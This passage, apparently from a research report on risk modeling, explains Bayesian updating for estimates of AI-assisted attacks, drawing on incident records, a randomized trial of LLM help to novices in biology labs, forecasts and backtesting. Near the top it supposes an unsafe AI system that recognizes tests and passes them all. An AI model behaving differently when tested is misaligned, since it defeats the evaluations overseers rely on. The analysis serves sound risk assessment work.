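confidence = 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

This confidence rises from 90% with no tests to 96% after 100 and 99.3% after 300. But confidence in the expert's bound of 1 in 1,000 never rises above 90%, because the true rate could be just above that bound, and clean tests can't distinguish that from a rate at the bound. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the results approach those of ordinary updating as the expert specifies more of the prior.

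Both methods assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an AI system is safe, a 25% chance that it is unsafe and fails 5% of tests, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe but recognizes tests and passes them all. After 100 clean tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 30% to 7%. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it, because almost all of the remaining 7% is the chance that the system is unsafe and recognizes tests.

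### Which incident records can support a rate

To turn a list of incidents into a rate, a modeler needs a consistent definition of an incident, a known period, and an estimate of the share that people report. For a rate of AI-assisted attacks, the records must also show whether the attackers used AI. The available records meet these conditions only in part:

| Records | What they can support | What is missing |
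|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints and insurance claims | Yearly rates of complaints or claims | The share of attacks that victims report or insure against |
| AI incident trackers, such as MIT's | A rough count of publicized incidents | A known reporting share and details of the AI tools |
| Software vulnerability databases | Yearly rates of published flaws | AI's role, in most cases |
| Threat intelligence reports | Evidence that attackers use a method | A count of all attempts |

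A modeler can use the first row for a baseline node if they estimate how much goes unreported. No row gives a usable rate of attacks that AI made possible. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on worried that developers publicize their successes but not their failures. They also suggested a model for AI reporting, NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which was set up because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators.

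Uncertainty about whether attackers used AI can matter more than any statistical refinement. Suppose a database lists 12 attacks in a year. Investigators confirmed that the attackers used AI in three, ruled it out in three and couldn't tell in the other six, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is between three and nine. With a Gamma(2, 1) prior, the estimated rate of such attacks ranges from 2.5 to 5.5 a year. Even the confirmed cases don't measure uplift, because some of those attackers would have succeeded without AI.

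Incident counts also change when reporting does. If a new law raises the share of attacks that are reported from 25% to 50%, recorded incidents double even if the number of attacks stays the same. One attack may also appear in a tracker, an insurer's records and the FBI's figures, so adding up the sources can count it three times.

### A trial with 153 novices

Randomized trials avoid many of these problems, because researchers know who had AI and count the failures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial by Active Site mentioned earlier. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to have internet access only and 77 to have AI as well, with the AI systems' safety classifiers turned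 off.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials, and could try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

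| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The success rate for the full sequence with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase. The difference on the cell task was not quite significant. AI users also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

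Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair for very large effects, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take a little over 300 people per group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study, with 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks.

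The trial informs one node, the chance that a novice with a laboratory and materials can carry out the main steps. It provides no data on how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain what they need, or whether they could combine the steps into one project, which participants didn't have to do.

### Forecasts made before the results

The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected in advance can serve as a prior. If a modeler gives the median of 27% for the AI group the weight of 20 trials (an invented figure), the prior is Beta(5.4, 14.6), and four successes among 77 people lower the estimate to 9.7%. But under this prior, the chance of four or fewer successes was only 0.8%, so the prior clearly conflicts with the data. Reducing its weight to four trials lowers the estimate to 6.3%. The superforecasters had been closer, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it.

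Sixty-five forecasters took a second survey after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a much smaller change than the fivefold gap between the forecast and actual success rates. The estimates also moved closer together, but conformity may partly explain this, because the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

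### What a null result in 2025 implies for later systems

The two groups in the trial deserve different weights in a later estimate. The internet-only group shows how hard the work is for novices without AI, and that difficulty changes slowly. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's leaders notes that this baseline had been a major point of disagreement. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, so the AI group's result goes out of date much faster.

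How quickly this result becomes outdated depends on why AI users failed. Many people took it as evidence that laboratory work requires hands-on skill that text can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29).

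Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI systems had made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If correct advice had given all 60 people a 41% chance, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. It is still a good reason not to assume that the null result will last.

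Evidence from computer-based work also supports this conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.) *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

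Suppose an expert who hadn't seen the trial put a novice's chance of success with a late-2026 system at 30%, with a strength of 20 trials. The estimate then depends heavily on the weight given to the AI group's four successes among 77:

| Weight for each participant | Updated estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 1 | 10% |

Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a 7% success rate if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 systems and 11% in 2030, which implies that they gave the 2025 result nearly full weight. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis. A weight between 0.1 and 0.3 now seems easier to defend, but running a new trial would be better than debating the weight. The trial cost $1.9 million, and the METR commentary recommends running such trials about twice a year.

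### Evidence about the final outcome

Some evidence concerns only the final outcome of a chain of steps. If attacks succeed less often than the model predicts, any of the steps could be harder than the experts thought, so the modeler has to revise the probabilities of all the steps together.

Suppose the chance of gaining access is either 0.6 or 0.3, the chance of spreading after that is also 0.6 or 0.3, and all four combinations are equally likely. Reliable records then show that 18 of 100 attempts got through both steps:

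| Access | Spreading, given access | Chance of both | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 25% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 25% | 49.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 25% | 49.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 25% | 1% |

The chance of both steps succeeding is now almost certainly 0.18, but each step's probability is still about equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.3. The data have linked the two probabilities, so if access is easy (0.6), spreading is almost certainly hard (0.3). A modeler who stored the updated nodes separately would lose that link and again allow both steps to be easy or both to be hard, which the data had ruled out.

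A simulation can update the experts' numbers while keeping the links between them. The modeler saves the values from each run, calculates the probability of the observed data under those values, and weights the run in proportion to that probability. If each run uses one expert's answers, this also gives more weight to experts whose answers fit the data better.

### Evidence the experts have already seen

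Bayes' rule requires a prior that doesn't already include the new data. In the opening example, the expert might have started with Beta(3, 7), a mean of 30%, then read about the ten failures and arrived at Beta(3, 17), a mean of 15%. A modeler who adds the same ten failures again wrongly lowers the mean to 10%.

Prominent results are easy to count twice. Most biosecurity specialists have probably heard of Active Site's trial, so a modeler who elicits their estimates now should not update those estimates with its results. Asking the experts to ignore the trial is unlikely to work, because people find it hard to set aside something they know. The modeler can instead ask each expert which data they relied on, record the date of every answer, and update only with evidence that came out after the answer or that the expert had not seen.

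Eliciting estimates before the results come out, as Parry and colleagues did, is even better. Conditional forecasts like theirs already give the updated estimate for a given result, and the modeler can compare them with the estimates the experts give once they know the result.

### Backtesting and asking again

Backtesting compares a model's estimates for a past period with what happened. A modeler might set the baselines from records up to 2025 and then compare the estimates for 2026 with that year's records, so that the model isn't tested on the data used to build it. If the model predicts 10 attacks and 14 are recorded, the gap is only weak evidence that the model is wrong, because a true rate of 10 a year would produce 14 or more attacks in about 14% of years.

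The published ransomware model arguably did worse. It implies slightly more than a third as many successful attacks per group as reports indicate. Underreporting can't explain the gap, because counting unreported attacks would widen it, but the reports may include kinds of attack that the model leaves out.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes these models are meant to predict have not occurred, and there are few good records of near misses. Backtesting on common attacks is therefore weak evidence about extreme ones. A model can also get the total right through errors that cancel out, such as doubling the number of groups and halving the attempts per group. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model by comparing its estimates with new trial results before adding those results to the model. A model that had used the 27% forecast for novices with AI would have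 failed such a test.

Workshop participants generally agreed that the numbers should be updated when important new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Their examples included a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack and the failure of one of the model's main assumptions. To notice such a failure, modelers need a list of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for each assumption.

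Some of these events call for a new elicitation instead of a formula. Bayes' rule can revise the chance that attackers get through a particular defense, but it can't add a route that the model left out. The modeler should also go back to the experts when:

- the node has changed its meaning, for example because "an attacker with AI" now directs a team of agents instead of asking a chatbot for advice
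- the data conflict sharply with the prior and nobody can explain why
- the answer depends mainly on how much weight old evidence gets, as it does for the null result of 2025.
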